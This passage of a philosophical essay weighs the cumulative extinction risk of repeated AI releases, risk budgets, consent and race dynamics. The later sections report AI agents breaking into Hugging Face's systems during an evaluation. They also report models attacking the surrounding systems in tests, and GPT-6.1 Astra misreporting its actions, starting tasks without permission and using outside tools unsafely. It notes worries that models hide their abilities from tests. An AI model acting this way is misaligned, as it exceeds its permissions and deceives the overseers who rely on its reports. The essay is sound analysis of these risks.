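The adviser's table treats Build as one decision, but companies build AI by releasing one system after another. Häggström therefore warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's 2% to each release. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for its successor and for every rival's model too. He points out that after a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

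If each of n releases independently carries a risk p, the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, 35 releases carry about a 51% chance, and 100 releases carry about 87%. To keep the total for 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

Someone who makes these decisions one at a time may never notice how the risks add up. Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". OpenAI likewise concluded in its GPT-4 report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed more research.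 Both projects went ahead, and humanity survived.

### When the risks aren't independent

We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. The physicists were uncertain about a fixed fact, so once they had tested one bomb, testing another like it added almost nothing to that danger. AI could be similar. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's training methods produce systems that will turn on people, and that the first release would show whether they do. The total risk from 35 releases would then be 2%, rather than the 51% it would be if each release carried an independent 2% risk.

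Later AI systems are more capable than earlier ones, and the good behaviour of a system too weak to take over is poor evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. If the first release carries a risk of 0.01% and the risk doubles with each release, ten releases carry a total risk of about 10%. About half of that comes from the last release, so nine safe releases would give little reassurance about the tenth.

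Success might also end the series. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that trying to build AI as capable as humans differs from an ordinary draw from an urn, because success is supposed to make humanity safe enough that no more draws are needed. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of ending the danger for good. The chance that the series ends in extinction is then 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%, even with no limit on the number of releases. A developer who uses this argument has to explain why success would end the danger, since a rival could still build an unsafe system afterwards.

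### The scope problem

A precautionary rule that forbids only risks above some threshold can permit each AI release on its own but forbid the whole series. Vredenburgh takes this problem from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A government applying such a rule has to decide which choices to judge together. Vredenburgh thinks precaution will probably favour going ahead if the government judges a single release, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits to medicine, public services and the economy are significant. If it judges all the releases together, precaution will probably favour stopping.

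The government can't easily wait until it reaches the threshold, either. Thresholds are usually vague, so even when the government knows it is close, no single release seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to determine how far ahead governments look. Given how governments have handled climate change, she doubts they will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI.

Expected value avoids part of this problem, as long as the adviser credits each release only with what it adds. Suppose Hold back is worth 95, and reaching the success worth 100 takes three releases with a 2% risk each. Her break-even risk is 5%, so each release seems acceptable. But together they carry a 5.9% risk, so the whole course is worth 94.1, less than holding back. Her mistake was to count the full five-point gain three times. If each release adds about 1.7 points, a 2% chance of losing everything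 outweighs that gain, and she should refuse even the first release.

If the whole gain comes with the third release, a developer could be right to make that release even though nobody should have started the series. At the start she should refuse, because the course is worth 94.1. But if someone else has already made the first two releases and everyone has survived, the third is worth 98 and she should go ahead.

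### Drawing a line

*On extinction risk over time and AI* proposes refusing any increase in the risk of extinction, starting now. The post argues that if taking such a risk is reasonable once, it will be reasonable again and again, until one of the risks kills everyone. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because people can always postpone the stopping point. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 80 million.

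This argument depends on the risks staying large. If the first risk is 2% and each later one is half the one before, the total never reaches 4%, no matter how many steps are taken. The post also makes exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, so people have to compare probabilities again.

Nobody could refuse every risk of extinction. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't worry about releasing a model if the risk were one in 10³⁰. At one in a million he hesitates, since that means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, but he won't say that this number alone settles the matter.

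A government could instead set a fixed budget for the total risk of the whole course of AI development and subtract the risk of each release. It would then have to choose a scope at the beginning. Rules that ignore small risks let them add up, and a budget would guard against this. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. They then seem to need either a threshold or a clause that lets them overlook small differences in catastrophic risk. If half a percentage point is small enough to overlook, twenty releases could add almost ten points without anyone having to object. Under a 2% budget, the fifth such release would break the limit.

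However, a risk budget works only if people can estimate how much of it each release uses. To spread a 2% budget over 35 releases, they would have to tell a risk of one in 1,700 from a risk of one in 500, but Bostrom says that tests can rarely tell 10% from 20%. The scope problem also returns when people decide who shares the budget and how long it lasts. If ten companies each get their own 2%, the total risk is about 18%, and if the budget renews every decade, it sets no limit on the total risk over time.

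It is also unclear whether to count risks that humanity has already survived. After 34 safe releases, the budget may be nearly used up, but the earlier risks can no longer hurt anyone, and they don't make the next release more dangerous. But if the government stops counting them, it can keep allowing releases until one kills everyone. I think a budget works best as a promise made at the start, with room to revise it if a release would clearly remove more danger than it adds. Someone outside the companies should probably have to approve the revision.

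### Bets that can end in ruin

Repeated bets need more caution than single bets when a loss rules out further betting. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin flip once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets everything each day, she will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but there is a 76% chance that she will have nothing. After 50 days, her average is huge only because of the one in 1.8 million chance that she has any money left.

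In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to bet so that money grows fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet, the Kelly criterion is

share of money to bet = 2 × probability of winning − 1

Here she bets half her money each day. It then typically grows by about 14% a day, and she never goes broke because she never bets it all.

Scott Alexander applies this to civilisation. He thinks science and technology are great bets because society recovered from failures like leaded petrol and thalidomide, and kept the gains. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, the likely result is some deadly accidents and a great deal of abundance. If they try ten technologies that each have an even chance of killing everyone, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Building a technology that could destroy the world means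 betting everything, so he would judge it differently from the rest.

But the Kelly criterion is consistent with expected utility. Following it means placing the same bets as someone who maximises expected utility and whose utility is the logarithm of her money, which is Jones's formula with θ set at 1. For her, having nothing is infinitely bad. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should bet everything every day, and most people would take that as a sign that nobody values money that way.

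The adviser's table already includes a value for ruin, so she needs no extra penalty for it as long as the 100 for success stands for the whole future. If the 100 stands only for the benefits of the next model, she has left out most of the loss. Alexander doesn't rule out every bet that risks ruin. He accepts that the first vaccination had some absurdly small chance of causing a catastrophe, and he finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

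A developer could answer that building AI is a series of small bets, in which one does a little research, sees how it goes and then does more. That is good Kelly betting as long as the failures along the way are survivable, but it is hard to know which release will be the first whose failure would not be.

### What waiting is worth

Launching an uncontrollable AI is irreversible, while a decision to wait usually isn't. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed such choices, including whether to develop a wilderness. A wilderness preserved this year can still be developed next year, when people may know more about what it is worth, but once developed it can't be restored. Someone who ignores the chance of learning more will therefore be too quick to develop. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists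 even for people who aren't risk-averse.

At a 30% risk, Build is worth 70 and Hold back is worth 40, so the adviser would build if she had to choose today. A perfect test, like the one she considered at a 50% risk, would raise the value of her plan to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

Waiting is therefore worth up to 12 points, all from the 30% of cases in which she ends up with 40 instead of 0.

Real tests make mistakes and take time. In the table below, the imperfect tests wrongly fail 10% of controllable systems, and she builds only if the system passes. In the last column, people die while waiting for the result, so a later success is worth 90 instead of 100.

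| Plan | Value if waiting costs nothing | Value if waiting lowers success to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now without a test | 70 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 82 | 75 |
| Test that catches 80% of uncontrollable systems | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| Test that catches 50% of uncontrollable systems | 71.8 | 65.5 |

With the perfect test, waiting is worthwhile unless it lowers the value of success by more than about 17 points. With the test that catches 80%, the limit is about nine points, so a delay that lowers the value of success to 90 is too long. Bostrom's model of launching after a series of tests involves the same trade-off.

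A test can be too inaccurate to be useful, even if running it has no downside. Suppose a test catches half of the uncontrollable systems but also fails a quarter of the controllable ones. A failure raises the risk from 30% to only about 46%, which is still below her break-even risk of 60%, so she would build the system whether it passed or failed.

A test can also be worse than useless if, as Häggström fears, clever systems hide their abilities from it. He notes that OpenAI's 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework listed this behaviour among those the company was still studying and not yet testing for. If uncontrollable systems pass as often as controllable ones, a pass leaves the risk at 30%, and an adviser who thinks it has fallen to 9% is wrongly reassured.

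The value of waiting also depends on whose lives count, and for the people who die during the delay, waiting is irreversible too. If Hold back is worth 3, as in Bostrom's simplest model, avoiding a catastrophe saves very little, and even a perfect test is worth only 0.9 points. If Hold back is worth 95, the adviser would already hold back at a 30% risk, and a perfect test would matter mainly because it might show her that she could build safely.

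### Do developers act on evidence?

Waiting for evidence helps only if someone will act on it. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on powerful AI. Vredenburgh answers that it would be wrong to plan for such an accident. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident is using the victims as a means to an end. But a regulator who doesn't intend one has to rely on luck, because the accident must be bad enough to cause a ban without ending humanity.

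An accident in July 2026 did lead developers to slow down, though not to a ban. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

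OpenAI also had evidence from its own tests. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. The delays were expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

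The pauses were also fairly short. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, that its safeguards were good enough for release, and that the large training run could restart. That run had resumed on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Part of the evidence came from a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. An older model tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen.

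*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a trial, among the company's own staff, of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model misbehaved in new ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build better tests. This approach is sensible as long as the failures are small enough to learn from.

OpenAI also called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the model misreported its actions more often than the previous version, started tasks without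 permission, and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks, so OpenAI had something to lose by not releasing it. InfoCity also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, though not of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has weakened its promise to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how early safety policies at leading AI companies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing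 development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A company might understandably want that exception, since pausing alone may just give the lead to a less careful rival. This is partly why some people call for a coordinated slowdown. But a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. Without one, a company has to decide again at every release, when the added risk looks small and the competition looks close. After dropping its promise, Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

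These cases show that developers do sometimes act on evidence, even at considerable cost. But they were responding to failures that everyone survived, and OpenAI's framework grades one model at a time. GPT-6.1 Astra may also return in another form, because OpenAI plans to use its base for further training and new models. The company says it will look for the root causes of the problems, which is the right thing to do. If a developer instead kept adjusting a dangerous model until it passed, small risks would add up again. A test that catches such a model 80% of the time has a 67% chance of letting it through at least once in five independent attempts.

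## Who may accept the risk for everyone?

The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. A serious enough mistake could have killed people who had never heard of those decisions. Yeatman and the patients who chose surgery accepted the worst case for themselves, but a developer who accepts extinction also accepts it for eight billion other people.

Häggström illustrates the difference with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Altman had no reliable figure for the risk, far more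 was at stake, and he had not asked the people exposed to it. Häggström thinks each difference obliges Altman to be more careful than the driver.

The comparison with a driver who jumps a gap in a bridge to save five minutes fits the stakes less clearly, because AI could do far more good than that. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. She might beg the driver to jump while the others beg him not to. If he stops, she may die, and she hasn't agreed to that risk any more than the others have agreed to the jump.

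### A veto for everyone

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, meaning that she understands the risks and can refuse. If AI developers needed the same consent from everyone their systems might kill, any one person could veto the project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström draws on, objects that this would in effect prohibit any project that affects a great many people. Even if only one person in a million refused to allow advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström adds that technological progress, which has created so much wealth, would stop. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would also have no way to veto the delay.

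Hansson thinks an arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström agrees that the medical idea fits badly here and asks for collective consent instead. He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand the subject, and he saw no such elections in 2025. He thinks developers need this consent even if nobody dies, because success would also transform the labour market and the rest of society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

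No institution exists that could hold a worldwide vote on whether to accept the risk. An American election could give an American company a kind of permission, but people in Kenya would face the same risk of extinction and have no vote. Even if 60% of the world voted to go ahead, the other 3.2 billion people would face a danger they had rejected or never agreed to. Democracies often impose risks on a minority, as they do with speed limits and power stations, but the losing side can usually try to change the decision at the next election. Extinction would make that impossible, which is a good reason to require much more than a 51% majority.

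*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives another reason to ask a wide range of people. Philosophers disagree about what makes a future good, and every moral theory has some implications that most people find wrong. Cremer and Kemp therefore think it is risky to let a small and unusual group decide which risks are worth taking. They were criticising researchers who study human extinction, many of whom share a utilitarian outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. The criticism applies at least as well to the heads of a few AI companies, and to any small group that wanted to ban AI for everyone.

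Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition, under which an elite is a group that has the power to decide and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. An assembly drawn by lot would not be an elite in this sense, and if its members had months to study AI, they would know more about it than most voters do. However, a person who never agreed to be bound by the assembly could still make Hansson's complaint.

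### People who can't vote

Parents consent to medical treatment for their children, and they ought to choose what is best for the child. A parent voting on advanced AI has interests of her own, and they can differ from her child's. Suppose success would give everyone 20 more years and failure would kill everyone at once. If only years of life count, the break-even risk for someone with n years left is

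20 / (n + 20)

A patient with one year to live should accept a risk of up to 95%, an 80-year-old with eight years left up to 71%, and a ten-year-old with 70 years left up to 22%. At a 40% risk, the grandparents could outvote the parents, while the children, who have the most to lose, would have no vote. Age matters much less to someone who expects to gain 1,400 years from AI, as in Bostrom's simplest model. Even the ten-year-old should then accept a 95% risk.

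In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) makes a similar point about desperate people. He guesses that most of his readers wouldn't play Russian roulette for a million dollars, but someone who is broke and can't afford to cure her illness might. Baum concludes that improving people's lives in other ways, from cutting greenhouse gas emissions to helping the poor, can make a gamble on AI less tempting. But even if desperation gives someone a good reason to risk her own life, it doesn't entitle her to risk other people's.

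Future people can't be consulted. A delegate could speak for them, but someone would have to decide how much her vote counted. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which is more than a million for every person alive now. If each had a vote, the delegate would always outvote the living. On the person-affecting view, she would have no votes, because nobody loses anything by never existing. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people don't give possible lives the same weight as actual ones, and they want much more research into public opinion. Häggström has come to think that arguing from future people's interests is an "impractical detour", since people alive today have enough reason to object.

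### What the public would accept

Häggström guessed, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a very long life. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians about a similar trade-off. Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's method, the extra 20 years alone would justify a 33% risk for the average person.

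In the same survey, 80% of Australians supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Bostrom's simplest assumptions favour launching now over waiting ten years. Launching at a 5% risk gives people another 1,330 years on average, while waiting ten years for a 0.5% risk gives them about 1,090, because more than a fifth of them die before the launch. The Australians may care about more than their own life expectancy, or they may not believe that AI would let anyone live for a thousand years, since the survey question, as Noetel reports it, included no such promise.

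Noetel paraphrases the questions, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers to questions like these, as they did when Schubert and his colleagues asked people to compare catastrophes. "Catastrophic" could cover a disaster that kills millions as well as one that kills everyone. Saying in a survey that you would accept a ten-year delay is also easier than living through it with a sick child. People who were told the risk was 1% may not have believed it, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

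Noetel also reports that 94% of the Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. That rate is harder to use as a limit, because forecasts of catastrophe from AI cover decades, while the aviation figure is per flight. But it would be hard to read the answer as consent to a 5% risk.

Americans seem torn over whether to develop expert-level and superhuman AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, analysed a survey in which majorities thought the benefits were good reasons to develop such AI and the risks were good reasons not to. Just under half could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could judge its ability to resist being shut down, so Americans are not yet close to being Häggström's well-informed electorate. The two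 surveys cover only two rich countries, so they are weak evidence of what a majority of the world would accept.

### The first nuclear test

Small groups have taken this kind of gamble for everyone before. The Manhattan Project did so in July 1945 with Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, the three physicists who studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

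Häggström treats that caveat as a warning the project ignored. But his reference list dates the physicists' report to 1946, a year after the test. Their calculations may be older, but the sentence is weak evidence of what anyone knew or said in July 1945. It does suggest that some doubt remained after the first bombs had gone off.

Baum writes that Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, and that the Americans believed the bomb could make Japan give up without a long and bloody invasion. The risk of igniting the atmosphere fell on people in every country, including those who would soon die in Hiroshima. The Americans could hardly have asked the public about this risk, because the project was secret.

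Baum calls such choices great downside dilemmas. Civilisation must either take a risk that could greatly improve life but could also destroy civilisation, or forgo the improvement. His other historical example is a radio message astronomers sent in 1974 from Arecibo in Puerto Rico towards stars 25,000 light years away. They exposed all of humanity to any hostile aliens who might receive it, though a reply would take about 50,000 years to arrive.

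He thinks that newer technologies, including advanced AI, carry much higher probabilities of catastrophe than these two cases did. The physicists thought ignition extremely unlikely and had calculations to support this. AI developers have no comparable calculations, and some of them put the risk at 10% or more. Anyone who thinks the Trinity decision was reckless should therefore be much more worried about AI. Someone who thinks it was justified can't use it as a precedent for taking a 10% risk in peacetime, because the Trinity risk was thought to be tiny and was taken during a war.

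Baum doesn't rule out building AI. He asks what humanity should do if launching an AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but not launching it left a 60% chance that something else would. If survival is all that matters, launching is better. But the 60% risk would probably be spread over a long time, and people could try to reduce it, whereas nobody could undo a launch.

Baum is stricter about geoengineering, which in his example means spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly and might destroy an already struggling civilisation. Baum suggests that it may be best to abstain from geoengineering, however painful global warming gets and however unlikely an abrupt halt is. His suggestion resembles the strict acceptance condition, but it concerns a case where civilisation could survive without the technology.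 In his AI example, civilisation might not survive without the technology, so abstaining is no longer safe.

### If others will build it anyway

Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb. Many developers go further and argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, refusing to take part saves nobody, and it is better for a careful company to build it first.

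This can be true. Suppose a rival working alone would build AI with a 30% risk of extinction. A more careful company, whose AI would carry a 25% risk, enters the race and has an even chance of winning. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 30% = 27.5%

Entering has made everyone a little safer. But competition may lead both companies to cut corners. If it adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the total becomes

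0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 35% = 32.5%

Now everyone would be safer if the careful company had stayed out. Even if it were certain to win, the risk would be 30%, the same as without it. In general, entering reduces the risk only if

chance of winning × (rival's risk − entrant's risk) > risk added by the race

With these numbers the left side is 2.5 points, so the argument holds only if the race adds less than that. A developer making the argument should be able to explain why its entry won't speed up its rivals.

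The argument also holds only if the rival is almost certain to build. Suppose the race adds no risk, but the rival has only an 80% chance of building if the careful company stays out. The risk of extinction is then 24% if the company stays out, and 27.5% if it enters and one of the two is sure to succeed. On these figures, a company that wants to minimise the risk should enter only if its rival is at least 92% likely to build alone.

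Each company can also give another a reason to race. According to Häggström, DeepMind was founded to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In the example, a second careful company might join with the same 25% risk and an equal chance of winning. If its entry added another five percentage points to everyone's risk, the total would rise from 32.5% to about 36.7%. Both careful companies could sincerely believe they were making the world safer, though they might be wrong about being the careful ones.

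Individual employees face a version of the same choice. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who thinks the company will probably destroy the world whether or not they work there, and who reasons that staying at least brings a very high salary. The supplement treats this sort of explanation as overdone and puts more weight on wishful thinking and a culture that has got used to extreme risks.

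The rival in this argument is often China. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that OpenAI's people didn't cite China as their reason when the company began, and that anyone who thought both racing and losing would be horrible should at least bring up a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race as a collective action problem, in which all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate to stop. A developer that says stopping alone would be pointless can consistently support everyone stopping together. If it opposes a joint stop, its rivals aren't the real reason it keeps going.

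Anthropic defends its part in the race by saying that it can improve how others behave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". When people join because of some responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If the careful company in the example got its rival to cut its risk from 30% to 20% in this way, the total would be 27.5%, including the five points the race adds. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

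A careful AI developer whose entry lowers the total risk has a decent answer to the complaint that people haven't consented to that risk, since everyone has some reason to want it there. But its answer depends on a less careful developer going ahead otherwise, and the people at risk could reply that someone should stop both.

### Executives who acknowledge the danger

The leaders of the main AI companies have publicly acknowledged that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction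 within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, which he said left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. If Anyone Builds It compares him with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The comparison shows how unusual his attitude would be in other kinds of engineering. But whether a risk of that size is worth taking also depends on how good holding back would be, so his figures alone don't show that he is being reckless.

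Musk has come closest to publicly accepting the worst case. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes remarks from 2025 in which he said that AI was going to happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought it would most likely be good for humanity, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

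Musk made this remark offhand, and he had also spent years warning about AI. Taken at face value, it offers no comfort to people who don't share his curiosity. Someone who says this before boarding an experimental rocket is risking only his own life, but advanced AI could also harm people who never accepted the risk.

A few people claim instead that it might not be so bad if AI replaced humanity. Musk fell out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, over this. According to an account quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Musk said that machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since other species have also had successors. Page and Sutton question whether this outcome should be valued at zero, as it is in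 the adviser's table. They are free to argue for a higher number, but a developer who acted on it would be risking other people's lives on the basis of a moral view that most of those people would probably reject.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that many executives have never really absorbed what they say, and haven't felt what you would expect someone to feel about killing two billion children. If so, they have acknowledged the worst case only in words. This is speculation about private thoughts, as Häggström says of his own attempt to explain them. An executive could also have imagined the worst case fully and decided to go on.

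### Calls to slow down

Earlier in 2026, Amodei had ended an essay on AI's risks with the words "We have no time to lose". Häggström thought the essay showed that Amodei saw himself as a superhero and might launch superintelligence without properly asking anyone. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. In the months before the essay, he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

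NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* sets out Amodei's three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their offices and systems, and let them publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. Governments would then seek a worldwide agreement, particularly with China, that allowed for the risk of secret cheating. Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, development would continue only if there were evidence of specific safety properties.

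Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece. China was more suspicious, fearing that American companies were coordinating to stop it from catching up. Amodei has given China some reason for this fear, since he also wants to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to it. Any worldwide agreement would need to offer China more than permanent second place in AI.

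Observer argues that companies should slow the release of new models but not their development, much as drug companies invent freely but must test a drug before selling it. But an unreleased model can already be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Häggström points out that even safety testing requires deploying a model internally first. Unlike participants in drug trials, the people such a model could harm have not volunteered.

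In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should set the pace at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and would help to write the rules for its competitors. A company in the lead may well benefit from a slowdown. The slowdown could still be a good idea, but the company's interest in it is a reason to have someone else decide how long it lasts and check that the company obeys it too.

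In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. His post announcing the essay, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, to keep humans involved in AI development. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, though four in five of the Australians in Noetel's survey would have supported waiting ten years.

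Zvi quotes Amodei's view that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Embedded evaluators could help the public judge whether that is true of a particular company, but they couldn't accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf. Elected legislators have a better claim to do that, at least for their own voters, and a law limiting the speed of AI development would give people outside the companies some control over it. Most of the world would still depend on a decision made by another country's legislature.
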